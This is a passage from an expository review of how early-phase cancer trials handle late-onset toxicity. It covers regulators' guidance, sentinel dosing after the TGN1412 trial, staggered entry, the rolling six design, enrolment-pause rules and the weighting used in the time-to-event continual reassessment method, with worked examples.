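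Ipilimumab, an immunotherapy, is a counterexample. Wages and colleagues describe a comparison of two doses in which median survival was 15.7 months at 10 mg per kilogram and 11.5 months at 3 mg per kilogram. The higher dose also caused more immune-related side effects, so an unconverted target could have excluded it even though patients lived longer on it. Keeping 0.30 for a longer window is therefore easier to defend when the team has evidence that the drug's benefit levels off below the MTD.

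### The case for a longer window

The main argument for a longer window is that patients now take many cancer drugs for months or years. A dose could carry a 5 percent risk of a DLT in the first cycle and 15 percent in each of the next two, for a total of 31 percent over the three cycles. In a trial with a one-cycle window and a target of 30 percent, this dose would look very safe and escalation would continue.

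Doctors can later lower the dose for patients who tolerate it poorly, but by then the trial may have set the standard dose for everyone else. Ratain reports that 38 percent of patients taking ceritinib needed a lower dose because of severe or persistent stomach and gut side effects. The FDA had given the drug accelerated approval on the basis of a phase I trial. With so little research between the first trial and approval, researchers had few opportunities to correct the dose before doctors began prescribing the drug.

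Wages and colleagues report that several immunotherapy trials have already extended their observation windows. *Dose optimization in cancer drug development* (2025), a review based on a workshop, concludes that choosing an MTD from the first course of treatment is no longer appropriate for targeted drugs and immunotherapies.

A longer window does not help with every tolerability problem. If only toxicities of grade 3 or worse count as DLTs, investigators could follow a patient with constant grade 2 diarrhoea for a year without recording a DLT. The European Medicines Agency suggests that the definition of a DLT may need to include persistent milder toxicities. It also suggests distinguishing between acute toxicity in the first cycle, prolonged toxicity that makes the drug hard to tolerate, and severe toxicity that appears late.

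### The case against

Overlapping cohorts reduce the delay and the number of patients turned away, which are the most obvious objections, but they do not solve the problem Ratain raised about symptoms of the cancer itself.

Suppose the cancer causes a severe symptom in 5 percent of patients per cycle and investigators mistake each one for a toxicity. At a dose with a true first-cycle risk of 30 percent, they would measure 33.5 percent over one cycle. Over three cycles, they would measure 47.8 percent when the true risk is 39.1 percent. The error grows from 3.5 percentage points to 8.7, and it always lowers the recommended dose. In practice, the error could grow faster as the cancer advances.

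Ratain concluded that phase I trials cannot settle questions about chronic toxicity and that researchers should compare doses in randomised phase II trials. Randomisation deals with the problem of attribution, because symptoms of the cancer should be about equally common at each dose. If fatigue is more common at the higher dose, the drug is the likely cause. These trials also include more patients at each dose. However, investigators still have to decide which doses are safe enough to compare using only the phase I results.

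### A short window for escalation and a longer one for the final dose

Postel-Vinay's group recommended escalating on first-cycle results but using all cycles to choose the final dose. The European Medicines Agency considers this compromise a reasonable way to balance the need to reach an active dose quickly against the possibility that patients will need dose reductions later. The agency asks investigators to report side effects by cycle and to base the recommended dose on the whole treatment period. Even a team using the 3+3 design can escalate on first-cycle results and then estimate the MTD from all cycles.

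In the ten-cohort example, the investigators would make a dose decision every six weeks and recommend a dose in week 72, once the last cohort had completed three cycles. The trial would take no longer than one with an 18-week window and overlapping cohorts, but it would handle late toxicities differently during escalation. Suppose two of the three patients in the third cohort, which started in week 12, have severe toxicities in their second cycle. Under a strict first-cycle rule, the fifth cohort could still start at a higher dose in week 24. If the design counted all three cycles, the investigators would take both events into account before assigning that dose.

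For this reason, the compromise suits drugs whose late toxicities doctors can reverse by lowering the dose or stopping the drug. It would be dangerous for a drug like fialuridine, because some patients died after they stopped taking it.

The final recommendation may also rest on data from very few patients. With six patients at a dose and the dropout rate assumed earlier, about two would complete three cycles. The FDA suggests backfilling, which means adding patients to doses the trial has already tested, to provide more long-term data while escalation continues.

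### What regulators recommend

The FDA began Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. Mirat Shah, its clinical lead, lists a short observation period for DLTs among the hallmarks of the traditional approach, along with few patients at each dose and little attention to other safety data. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues include late-onset toxicity among the evidence that the FDA wants companies to consider under the project (*Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, 2026).

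The FDA's 2024 dosage guidance does not specify a window length. It recommends comparing several doses, preferably in a randomised trial, before applying for approval. The FDA also asks companies to report how many patients receive all their planned doses, how many interrupt, reduce or stop treatment, and how soon the first change occurs. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA warns that it may put a trial on hold if the company has not justified the dose.

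The European Medicines Agency addresses the window more directly. Its guideline says that longer observation periods "may therefore be relevant to consider" for targeted drugs, and names the time-to-event continual reassessment method as one way to use later toxicities. The guideline also states that more than half of patients in these trials have their first severe toxicity after cycle 1, which appears to be wrong. In the 54-trial analysis by Postel-Vinay and colleagues, only 18.6 percent of patients did, and the "more than half" figure described toxicities rather than patients. The case for longer windows is therefore weaker than the guideline implies, although 18.6 percent is still a substantial share.

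The European position has not changed since. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guideline* (2025) sets out plans for a new version, with a draft due by April 2026 and a final text about 18 months later. The listed changes cover how trials define and analyse treatment effects, trials without a comparison group, blood cancers and treatment around the time of surgery, but not dose-finding or the observation window. In May 2026, EMA's *Evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* still listed the 2023 version as in force.

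The main American development is the FDA's August 2025 draft guidance on radioactive drugs, which the 2024 guidance did not specifically cover. Late radiation damage can affect the kidneys, salivary glands or bone marrow. Under the draft, a one-cycle window may be enough for escalation, but not for recommending a dose if patients will receive several cycles. The draft also recommends a fixed number of cycles, a limit on the total radioactivity each patient receives, and monitoring for at least five years after the last dose, or until death if life expectancy is shorter. In July 2026, the FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed it as a draft.

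According to RAPS, a regulatory news outlet, Eli Lilly objected that cumulative toxicity is not unique to radioactive drugs and that its cause is often hard to establish. A comment published by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) warned that completing full follow-up before each new phase could delay development unnecessarily. It suggested that the FDA set criteria for the length of follow-up and for using early clinical signs that predict late toxicity. A reliable early sign would let investigators keep a short window, but they would first have to show that it predicts the harm in question. In the fialuridine trial, liver enzymes did not predict the harm.

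## Staggered entry and rules for pausing enrolment

Even without a reliable early sign of late toxicity, investigators can limit how many people take a drug before its effects are known by spacing out when patients start. The stagger interval is the required wait between dosing one patient or cohort and the next. Investigators can choose it without a statistical model, but if a harm appears after the interval ends, the next patient may already have been dosed.

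### One patient ahead of the rest

In sentinel dosing, one person receives the drug and investigators watch them before treating the rest of the cohort. Investigators did not do this in a March 2006 London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly activates the immune system's T cells. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* that six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, in infusions 10 minutes apart. Five of the six developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusion. Blood pressure fell in all six after about four hours, and within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived after intensive care.

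The eight volunteers started at 10-minute intervals, so six had started by minute 50, the earliest the first could have been expected to develop a headache. The last started at minute 70. If staff had waited two hours after the first dose of the drug, they would probably have seen headache and back pain, but they might have put these down to something minor. With a one-day wait they could not have missed the reaction, and only one person would have been harmed.

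According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the TGN1412 investigators planned to treat each cohort in a single day and then observe it for 14 days before raising the dose. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the short gaps between volunteers in a cohort. The working party recommended that every protocol specify and justify a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person is treated. The interval also has to allow for laboratory delays. An off-site laboratory analysed the TGN1412 blood samples, and the doctors did not have the results as the volunteers deteriorated.

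A sentinel who receives a placebo provides no information about the drug. In the London trial, one of the first four volunteers, chosen at random, was due to receive a placebo, so there was a one in four chance that the first volunteer would get it. The Royal Statistical Society suggested treating people in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo. Six pairs need five intervals between them, while 12 people treated one at a time in random order need 11. Pairing saves six days if the interval is one day, but with a 13-week interval it would shorten the total from 143 weeks to 65.

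One person is also unlikely to reveal an uncommon reaction. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so any of the six would have served as a warning. If a reaction affects 30 percent of people at a dose, the sentinel has a 70 percent chance of avoiding it. After three patients treated one at a time, there is still a 34 percent chance that none has had it.

### Intervals within and between cohorts

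Staggering the whole cohort limits the damage further. If the first patient develops a toxicity after some delay, the number of patients already treated is that delay divided by the stagger interval, rounded up. The table applies this to a trial of ten patients, assuming the first is susceptible.

| Interval between patients | Treated before a toxicity at 1 hour | Treated before a toxicity at 10 days | Treated before a toxicity at 13 weeks | Time to enter all ten |
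|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 | 10 | 10 | 90 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 days |
| 1 week | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 36 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 117 weeks |

A one-day interval between patients would have been long enough for TGN1412 but too short for fialuridine, which caused the first liver failure in the 13th week. An interval shorter than the delay can still reduce the number of patients exposed. In a ten-patient trial with four weeks between patients, four would have started treatment by the time a 13-week toxicity appeared in the first, compared with all ten at one-day intervals. Enrolment would take 36 weeks instead of nine days.

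Intervals between cohorts protect patients from a higher dose. They also let investigators observe several people, which gives them a better chance of seeing a reaction that affects only some patients. However, these intervals do not protect people within the same cohort, and a delayed reaction can appear after the interval ends, just as it can after a short observation window.

EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) gives the example of a protocol that requires 48 hours of safety data from each person before the dose goes up. If someone has a serious reaction on day 7, the investigators may already have raised the dose. The guideline therefore calls for a review of results from all earlier cohorts, as well as the latest one, at every dose decision. A late reaction can then affect the next increase, although the review may come too late for people who have already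 received the higher dose.

### What regulators ask for

The European guideline covers first trials in people for all kinds of drugs. It makes sentinel dosing normal practice in every cohort, and companies that want to omit it must give a scientific reason. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, gathered comments on the draft from 22 companies, which accepted that some drugs need sentinel dosing or slow escalation but argued that the precautions should depend on the risk and that no single approach would suit every trial.

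The EMA does not set a standard interval. It depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how long its effects last and how much remains uncertain. For example, a drug that binds irreversibly to its target can keep acting after it has left the blood, which is a reason to watch the first person longer. Investigators may extend the review between cohorts if the protocol allows it, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it.

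This concern is stronger for cell and gene therapies, because a patient can stop taking a pill but usually cannot get rid of transplanted cells or an inserted gene. According to the FDA's 2015 guidance on early trials of these products, many of them persist in the body or remain active for a long time. Most first trials therefore give each patient a single dose. The guidance describes staggering the first several patients individually, then staggering cohorts, and continuing to stagger individuals at higher doses if the safety concern is serious enough.

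Under this guidance, the interval should be long enough to reveal acute and subacute harms, meaning those that appear at once or fairly soon. Investigators estimate the timing from animal studies and experience with related products. They should also consider a longer interval for products that are likely to stay active longer. But the FDA adds that the interval should be practical given the overall development timeline. No trial could wait years between patients because a gene therapy stays active that long. For slower harms, the guidance relies on follow-up, usually for at least a year per patient, while the trial continues.

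### The rolling six design

Staggering delays entry to protect patients. The rolling six design relaxes the wait instead, by letting up to six patients start at a dose while earlier results are still pending. Skolnik and colleagues proposed it in 2008 to shorten cancer trials in children. Frankel, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Model of a Queuing Approach for Patient Accrual*, set out the decision for each combination of results. When a new patient arrives, the investigators look at everyone treated at the current dose and apply these rules:

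1. If two or more patients have had a DLT, the new patient receives a lower dose.
2. If fewer than six patients have started, the new patient receives the same dose. The exception is when at least three have started and all have finished the window without a DLT, in which case the new patient receives the next higher dose.
3. If six patients have started, enrolment pauses. It reopens at the higher dose once five have finished without a DLT and the sixth has had none so far, or once all six have finished with only one DLT.

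Take the earlier example of a 28-day window and one eligible patient a week, with no DLTs.

| Day | Already started | Finished without a DLT | Decision for the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 14 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | Same dose |
| 21 | 3 | 0 | Same dose |
| 28 | 4 | 1 | Same dose |
| 35 | 5 | 2 | Same dose |
| 42 | 6 | 3 | Turn away |
| 49 | 6 | 4 | Turn away |
| 56 | 6 | 5 | Next higher dose |

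Under the 3+3 design, the trial would have raised the dose on day 42, two weeks sooner. Under the rolling six, it turned away two patients instead of three but took longer to raise the dose, because it had to wait for the extra patients it had admitted.

The rolling six is faster if one of the first three patients has a DLT, because the investigators then need six patients. Under the 3+3 design, they start three more patients on days 42, 49 and 56 and raise the dose on day 84. Under the rolling six, those three patients have already started by day 35, so the dose can go up on day 63. The rolling six can be slower when three patients would have been enough.

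Frankel and colleagues simulated a typical cancer trial with five dose levels, a 28-day window and a new candidate every ten days on average. The trial lasted a mean of 19.5 months with the 3+3 and 16.4 months with the rolling six. Part of the time saved probably comes from the spare patients in the rolling six. The simulation assumed that 20 percent of patients would leave without a usable result, based on 14 trials in California in which 75 of 375 did so. In the 3+3, each loss means recruiting a replacement and waiting another full window.

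Frankel and colleagues also tested a modified version that raises the dose as soon as three patients have finished without a DLT, if no pending patient has had one. This cut the mean duration to 13.0 months. In the weekly example, the dose would go up on day 42 with three patients still pending. If two of them then had DLTs, the investigators would have given the next patient a higher dose when the previous dose was already too toxic. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that this version is less conservative.

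None of these versions works well with a long window. Suppose the window is 18 weeks and one patient arrives every two weeks. Six patients start by week 10, and then enrolment closes until the fifth finishes in week 26. Seven patients arrive in the meantime and cannot join. This may explain why so few investigators use the design for late toxicity. The review *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2024) found that only five of 76 published rolling six trials had a window longer than the first cycle, compared with 43 of 61 trials that used the time-to-event continual reassessment method.

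A long window also distorts the results if investigators discard patients who leave early. They would count a patient who has a DLT in week 3 but discard one who leaves in week 10 without a DLT. In simulations by Frankel and colleagues, more dropouts tended to produce a lower MTD. They point out that if the window were long enough, everyone without a DLT would eventually drop out, so every dose would look toxic.

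### When waiting cannot change the decision

Before pausing enrolment, investigators can check whether the missing results could change the dose decision. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) recommends working out the decision twice, once for the best case, in which no pending patient has a DLT, and once for the worst case, in which all of them do. If the decision is the same in both cases, investigators gain nothing by waiting.

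The table shows this check for six patients at one dose. As in the rolling six, the investigators will raise the dose if at most one patient has a DLT, and lower it otherwise.

| Results so far | Best case | Worst case | Could waiting change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 finished without a DLT, 1 pending | 0 of 6: raise | 1 of 6: raise | No |
| 4 finished without a DLT, 2 pending | 0 of 6: raise | 2 of 6: lower | Yes |
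| 1 DLT, 4 finished without one, 1 pending | 1 of 6: raise | 2 of 6: lower | Yes |
| 2 DLTs, 2 finished without one, 2 pending | 2 of 6: lower | 4 of 6: lower | No |

The first row shows why the rolling six reopened on day 56 with one patient still pending, and the second shows its position on day 49, when the trial had to turn someone away.

The worst case can be very unlikely, though. Suppose the dose has a 25 percent risk of a DLT, spread evenly over the 28 days. On day 49, the two pending patients have completed 21 and 14 days, so their remaining risks are about 8 and 14 percent. The chance that both have a DLT is about 1 percent. The trial is therefore turning a patient away to wait for results that will almost certainly not change the decision.

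Late onset makes waiting more worthwhile. If every DLT occurred in the last week of the window, both pending patients would still face the full 25 percent risk, and the chance of two DLTs would be about 6 percent. The result of the best-case and worst-case check is the same in both situations because the check ignores probability. Investigators can use it to identify a pointless pause, but they need another method to decide whether any other pause is worthwhile.

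### Rules for suspending enrolment

Some rules pause a trial after harm has occurred. The FDA recommends that most early trials of cell and gene therapies specify a number or rate of serious events that will suspend enrolment and dosing. Investigators can then reduce the dose, exclude people at higher risk or monitor patients more closely, and resume if the trial is safe enough. In trials with healthy volunteers, the EMA guideline calls for dosing to stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe ones in the same cohort. These rules limit how many more people are exposed after the first warning, but they offer no protection while a late toxicity is still developing.

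Other rules pause a trial because too little follow-up is available, even if nobody has been harmed. The simplest rule sets a fixed minimum for follow-up. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial of olaparib with chemotherapy and radiotherapy that had a one-year observation window. Investigators could raise the dose only after at least three patients had each been exposed for three months. CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer, is stricter at the start because it follows its first three patients for the full 24-week window before any increase.

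Polley and colleagues proposed a suspension rule based on a straight line that falls as follow-up time increases. As an invented example, suppose the required pause is half the average follow-up still missing. Three patients who have completed 20, 13 and 6 days of a 28-day window have an average of 13 days, so 15 are missing and the pause is seven and a half days. If they had completed 24 days on average, the pause would be two days. A rule like this is easy to apply, but it treats every day of follow-up as equally informative.

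Bekele and colleagues instead suspend enrolment when the predicted risk of toxicity for future patients is too high. In a simplified example, suppose a dose is equally likely to have a DLT risk of 15 or 45 percent, so the predicted risk for the next patient starts at the average, 30 percent. Three patients start on the same day. As time passes without a DLT, the lower risk becomes more plausible and the prediction falls. The investigators will not enrol anyone else while it exceeds 25 percent.

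| Share of the window completed | Predicted risk if DLTs are spread evenly | Predicted risk if all DLTs come in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 75% | 24% | 30% |
| 100% | 21% | 21% |

If DLTs are spread evenly over a 28-day window, enrolment could reopen after about two and a half weeks. If they all come in the last quarter, three weeks without a DLT provide no reassurance, and the trial would stay closed until about day 26. A team that wrongly assumed an even spread would reopen about a week too early. Investigators can use the rule to weigh the risk of continuing, which the best-case and worst-case check does not allow, but the rule depends on an assumption about timing that they often cannot verify in advance.

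Van Werkhoven and colleagues consider it essential to simulate a trial before it starts, including the recruitment rate and any pauses in enrolment. A rule that rarely pauses a trial with slow recruitment could pause one with fast recruitment for much of its duration.

### The patients turned away

A patient who arrives during a pause may not be able to wait for it to end. Frankel and colleagues assumed in their simulations that nobody would wait, and that these patients would join another phase I trial or receive treatment outside a study. Patients with another suitable trial nearby may lose little, but others may have no treatment left to try.

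How much such a patient loses also depends on the dose. Early in a trial, the available dose may be too low to help. Near the MTD, the drug is more likely to work but also more likely to cause serious harm, so investigators have the most reason to pause then. The case for admitting someone during a pause is therefore strongest when a dose that earlier patients have tolerated is still available, because investigators can delay the dose increase without closing the trial.

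Pauses also affect later patients, because the larger trials that follow a phase I trial cannot start until it finishes. Phase I cancer trials take a median of about 32 months, according to Frankel and colleagues. Their modified 3+3 design enrols a few more patients at the current dose while other patients' results are pending. In the typical trial they simulated, it reduced the mean duration from 19.5 to 15.8 months and allowed 2.8 more patients to be treated on average. When the observation window was 56 days and two-thirds of patients left without a usable result, it saved almost ten months and allowed 3.2 more patients to be treated.

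## The time-to-event continual reassessment method

Pausing enrolment protects patients while results are pending, but a long observation window makes the pauses long. In *Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late‐Onset Toxicities*, Cheung and Chappell (2000) proposed keeping the trial open and counting the follow-up that pending patients have already completed. They called this the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM). In their simulations, a trial that would have taken up to 12 years with the ordinary CRM took two to four years, with comparable accuracy and safety. In *Shift Models for Dose-Finding in Ordered Groups with Late-Onset Toxicity*, Hawila and Wages (2025) list it as one of the two most popular designs for late toxicities.

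### How the method chooses a dose

The method changes one part of the ordinary CRM, the way it counts patients who have not finished the window. The prior guesses, the curve with its single unknown number β and the rule for choosing a dose stay the same. When a new patient arrives, the statistician takes three steps:

1. Give each earlier patient a weight. Patients who have had a DLT or finished the window have a weight of 1. A pending patient followed for t weeks of a T-week window has a weight of t/T.
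2. Multiply together the contributions of all the patients. The result, the weighted likelihood, measures how well each value of β fits the data so far.
3. Use the weighted likelihood to update β and the DLT probability at every dose, then recommend the dose closest to the target.

If F is the DLT probability at a patient's dose, the contributions in step 2 are:

patient with a DLT: F

patient without a DLT: 1 − (t/T) × F

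The second formula is the probability of having no DLT by week t, assuming that DLTs are equally likely at any time in the window. Half of the DLTs would then occur in the first half of the window, so if F is 30 percent, a patient has a 15 percent chance of a DLT by the midpoint and an 85 percent chance of none. At the end of the window, t equals T and the contribution becomes 1 − F, as in the ordinary CRM.

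A DLT counts in full on the day it happens because the patient's outcome is then certain. Evidence of safety builds up gradually, so the recommended dose can rise from one week to the next even if no new patients have enrolled. Zhou and Ji cite a proof that the method will not raise the dose immediately after a DLT or lower it during a period without one, as long as weights never fall with longer follow-up.

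### Three patients without a DLT

Suppose three patients have received the same dose and none has had a DLT. One has finished the window, one is halfway through and one has completed a quarter. The table shows how well two possible DLT probabilities fit these results.

| Patient | Weight | Contribution if F = 0.1 | Contribution if F = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
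| One quarter | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| All three multiplied | | 0.834 | 0.550 |

The results are about 1.5 times as probable if the DLT probability is 10 percent as if it is 30 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.834 / 0.550). If the investigators had thought the two values equally likely beforehand, they would now put a 60 percent probability on the lower one.

If they ignored the pending patients, only the first row would count, and the ratio would be 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. If they treated all three patients as finished, it would be (0.9/0.7)³, or 2.13. The weighted result falls between these two because the pending patients have provided some evidence of safety but could still have DLTs.

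A single DLT outweighs this evidence. If the third patient had a DLT a quarter of the way through the window, that patient's contributions would be 0.1 and 0.3, and the results would be about 2.1 times as likely under the higher probability as under the lower one.

### How the weights can change the dose

A real decision uses results from several doses. *TITE-CRM and TITE-NBG*, a guide to dose-finding software, gives an example with five doses, whose DLT rates are initially guessed to be 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55 percent, and a target rate of 25 percent. Two patients at dose 1 have finished without a DLT. At dose 2, one patient has finished without a DLT and another has completed 90 percent of the window. At dose 3, one patient has had a DLT and another is halfway through without one.

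The guide uses an S-shaped curve in which the log odds of a DLT are 3 + exp(β) × d. Each dose has its own d, set so that the curve matches the prior guesses when β is 0. The prior for β is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.34. After the update, the estimated probability of a DLT is 16 percent at dose 2 and 31 percent at dose 3. Dose 3 is closer to the target, so the next patient receives it.

Repeating the calculation with other weights for the two pending patients gives the following results.

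| How the pending patients count | Weights | Estimate at dose 2 | Estimate at dose 3 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 and 0 | 24% | 40% | 2 |
| In proportion to follow-up | 0.9 and 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 3 |
| As if finished | 1 and 1 | 13% | 26% | 3 |

Ignoring pending patients makes the drug look more toxic than it is. A DLT in the first week counts immediately, but a patient who stays well does not count until the end of the window. Treating pending patients as finished has the opposite effect, because some may still have a DLT.

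### When DLTs come late in the window

Linear weights, which are proportional to follow-up, are correct only if DLTs occur evenly through the window. Suppose every DLT occurs in the last quarter of the window. In the three-patient example, neither pending patient has reached that point, so both would be well whether or not the dose was safe. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 1.29, the same as if the investigators had ignored them. Linear weights give 1.51 and overstate the safety of the dose.

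The same timing would change the decision in the six-patient example. The patient who has completed 90 percent of the window is 60 percent of the way through the dangerous last quarter, so the correct weight is 0.6 instead of 0.9. The patient at the midpoint should have a weight of 0. With these weights, the estimates are 21 percent at dose 2 and 36 percent at dose 3, so the next patient should receive dose 2 instead of dose 3, which linear weights would assign.

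The error grows with the number of pending patients. Hawila and Wages describe a trial with a 15-week window and one new patient a week, in which as many as 15 patients could join before the first one finishes. Suppose all of them receive the same dose, and DLTs occur only in the last quarter of the window. After 11 weeks, 11 patients have started and none has had a DLT. Linear weights would favour a DLT probability of 10 percent over 30 percent by about 2.7 to 1, although no patient has yet been followed long enough for a DLT to occur.

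Bekele and colleagues warned in *Monitoring late onset toxicities in phase I trials* that many patients may receive toxic doses before any late toxicity appears. Simulations by Zhou and Ji give an idea of the size of the problem. The simulated trials had a 28-day window, enrolled a new patient every ten days on average, and closed enrolment whenever more than half of the patients at the current dose had results pending. Zhou and Ji compared each decision with the one the ordinary CRM would have made with complete results.

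| TITE-CRM result | Half of DLTs in the second half of the window | 80% of DLTs in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the dose when it should have lowered it, per 1,000 decisions | 48.5 | 80.7 |
| Raised the dose when it should have kept it, per 1,000 decisions | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Patients treated above the MTD | 27.0% | 29.4% |
| Trials that chose the correct MTD | 55.4% | 55.3% |

Late onset made wrong decisions more common during the trial but hardly affected the final choice of dose. By the time the investigators chose the MTD, every patient had finished the window and the weights no longer mattered. The wrong decisions mostly affected patients who joined while others were pending. The effect on them was modest on average, partly because the suspension rule limited how many patients could be pending.

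Linear weights err in the other direction if DLTs come early. If they all occurred in the first quarter of the window, all three patients in the first example would already have passed the period of risk, and the correct ratio would be 2.13. The trial would then raise the dose more slowly than the evidence justified, and more patients might receive too little of the drug to benefit.

### Choosing different weights

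Investigators who know roughly when DLTs occur can divide the window into parts and estimate the share of DLTs that will occur in each. A patient's weight is then the total share expected by their current point in the window. For example, if investigators expect 10, 20 and 70 percent of DLTs in successive thirds of the window, a patient at the midpoint has a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the three-patient example, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.51 to 1.36.

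The lung cancer trial of olaparib, which had a one-year window, used weights of this kind. It began as a 3+3 trial, but the investigators switched to the TITE-CRM so that they could count late toxicities as DLTs, according to *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy*. Van Werkhoven and colleagues explain that the first three months received half of the total weight and the remaining nine months received the other half, because the investigators expected early toxicities, such as low blood counts, to be about as common as later ones, such as lung inflammation.

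| Months without a DLT | Linear weight | Weight in the olaparib trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

These weights gave patients more credit for early follow-up than linear weights would have. A head and neck cancer trial of radiotherapy with the drug AZD6738 gave even more. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* reports its weights as 60 percent after 8 weeks, 80 percent after 12 weeks and 100 percent after a year. Linear weights would have been 15 percent at 8 weeks and 23 percent at 12. Both trials used a long window because some late toxicity was expected, but their weights reflected an assumption that at least half of DLTs would come early. If that assumption was wrong, these weights would have overstated safety more than linear weights would.

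A team without reliable information on when DLTs tend to occur can let the weights adapt to the trial's own results. Cheung and Chappell's adaptive version divides the window at the time of each DLT observed so far and gives each interval an equal share of the weight. Suppose two patients in a trial with a 12-week window have had DLTs, in weeks 9 and 11. The intervals are weeks 0 to 9, 9 to 11 and 11 to 12, and each receives a third of the weight. A patient who has completed six weeks is two-thirds of the way through the first interval, so the patient's weight is two-thirds of one-third, or 0.22.

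Adaptive weights help least at the start of a trial, when the investigators know least about the drug. Until the first DLT there are no boundaries, so the weights are linear. The first DLTs are also a biased sample, because slower ones have not had time to appear. Even a completed trial provides little information about timing. Zhou and Ji estimate that a trial of 36 patients would have about seven DLTs, too few to estimate the distribution of DLT times well.

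Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, also argue that linear weights can raise the dose too quickly when toxicity comes late. They propose a different adaptive weight and report that it reduced the share of patients treated above the MTD from 34.0 to 20.2 percent in simulations. However, their formula sets a patient's weight to the probability that the patient will still have a DLT, which falls to zero when the patient finishes the window safely. Those patients would then provide no evidence of safety. A method that discards this evidence will tend to avoid high doses whenever DLTs occur, so the reduction is not good evidence for adaptive weights.

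Linear weights are simple and often work well enough. *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials* (2018) reports that they were "remarkably robust" in simulations of related designs. They are a reasonable default if the team has no information about when toxicity is likely to occur. But if a related drug is known to cause harm mainly in the third month of a three-month window, a team that uses linear weights ignores relevant evidence.

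### Minimum follow-up and slower entry

Even correct weights can allow the dose to rise too fast. Hawila and Wages describe one simulated trial with four doses, a three-month window and a new patient every half month. They used a version of the TITE-CRM that chooses separate doses for patients with good and poor prognoses. The first four patients received doses 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. When the fourth arrived, the first three had weights of one-half, one-third and one-sixth, which add up to one fully observed patient. The next three patients also received dose 4, and all three had DLTs.

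The simulation spread DLTs evenly through the window, so the linear weights were correct. Dose 4 was the right dose for patients with a good prognosis, who had a 21 percent risk of a DLT, but two of the three patients with DLTs had a poor prognosis and a 33 percent risk. Three DLTs in a row were bad luck, but the trial had reached its highest dose after six weeks, before any patient had completed the window.

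A minimum follow-up rule prevents this by delaying escalation while enrolment can continue at the current dose. One common version forbids an increase until at least one patient at the current dose has finished the window without a DLT. The olaparib trial required at least three patients with three months of follow-up each before any increase, so their combined weight was at least that of 1.5 patients who had finished the window.

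The rule protects patients only if the minimum is long enough for the harm to appear. Three months would reveal low blood counts but might miss lung inflammation that begins in the sixth month. CHARIOT, the oesophageal cancer trial, is testing radiotherapy and chemotherapy with M6620, a drug that blocks one of the proteins cells use to respond to DNA damage. To avoid missing late harm at the start, it requires its first three patients to complete the full 24-week window. After that, it makes a new decision for each patient, using the weights of those whose follow-up is incomplete.

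Slower entry also reduces the error in the weights. In the earlier example with a 15-week window, 11 patients had started by week 11. If the investigators had admitted one patient every five weeks, only three would have started by then, and linear weights would have favoured the lower DLT probability by about 1.3 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. Van Werkhoven and colleagues say trials commonly control entry by releasing a limited number of recruitment slots, especially at the start and just after a dose increase.

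These precautions reduce the time the method saves, but the saving can still be large. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reconstructs a pancreatic cancer trial of cisplatin with gemcitabine and radiotherapy. The trial took 75 weeks and would have taken an estimated 162 if each decision had required complete follow-up. Its protocol required two patients to complete at least nine weeks at a dose before the next patient could receive a higher one, but the fifth patient received a higher dose when only one patient had done so. The paper suggests that the investigators may have counted a total of 18 weeks of follow-up across all patients as equivalent to two patients completing nine weeks each.

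The two readings of that rule offer very different protection against late toxicity. Six patients followed for three weeks each also provide 18 weeks in total, but their follow-up would miss a DLT that begins in week 8. A protocol meant to detect late harm should therefore specify how long each patient must be followed, as the olaparib trial's did.

### Running the trial

The model's estimates can be wrong if the trial's records are out of date. If a patient has a DLT but the hospital has not yet reported it, the model counts that patient as DLT-free and gives the observation more weight each day. Van Werkhoven and colleagues found that staff sometimes entered data after long delays. To avoid this, the Netherlands Cancer Institute keeps a small separate database with only the information needed to choose the next dose. CHARIOT collects that information on a single form, which hospitals must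 complete before each dose meeting.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues also advise investigators never to follow the model's recommendation blindly. The model counts only DLTs, and the trial's definition of a DLT may leave out a serious problem. For example, severe difficulty swallowing is so common during chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer that trials usually do not count it as a DLT. If every patient at one dose developed it, the investigators might reasonably decide that the dose was too high, even with no DLTs.

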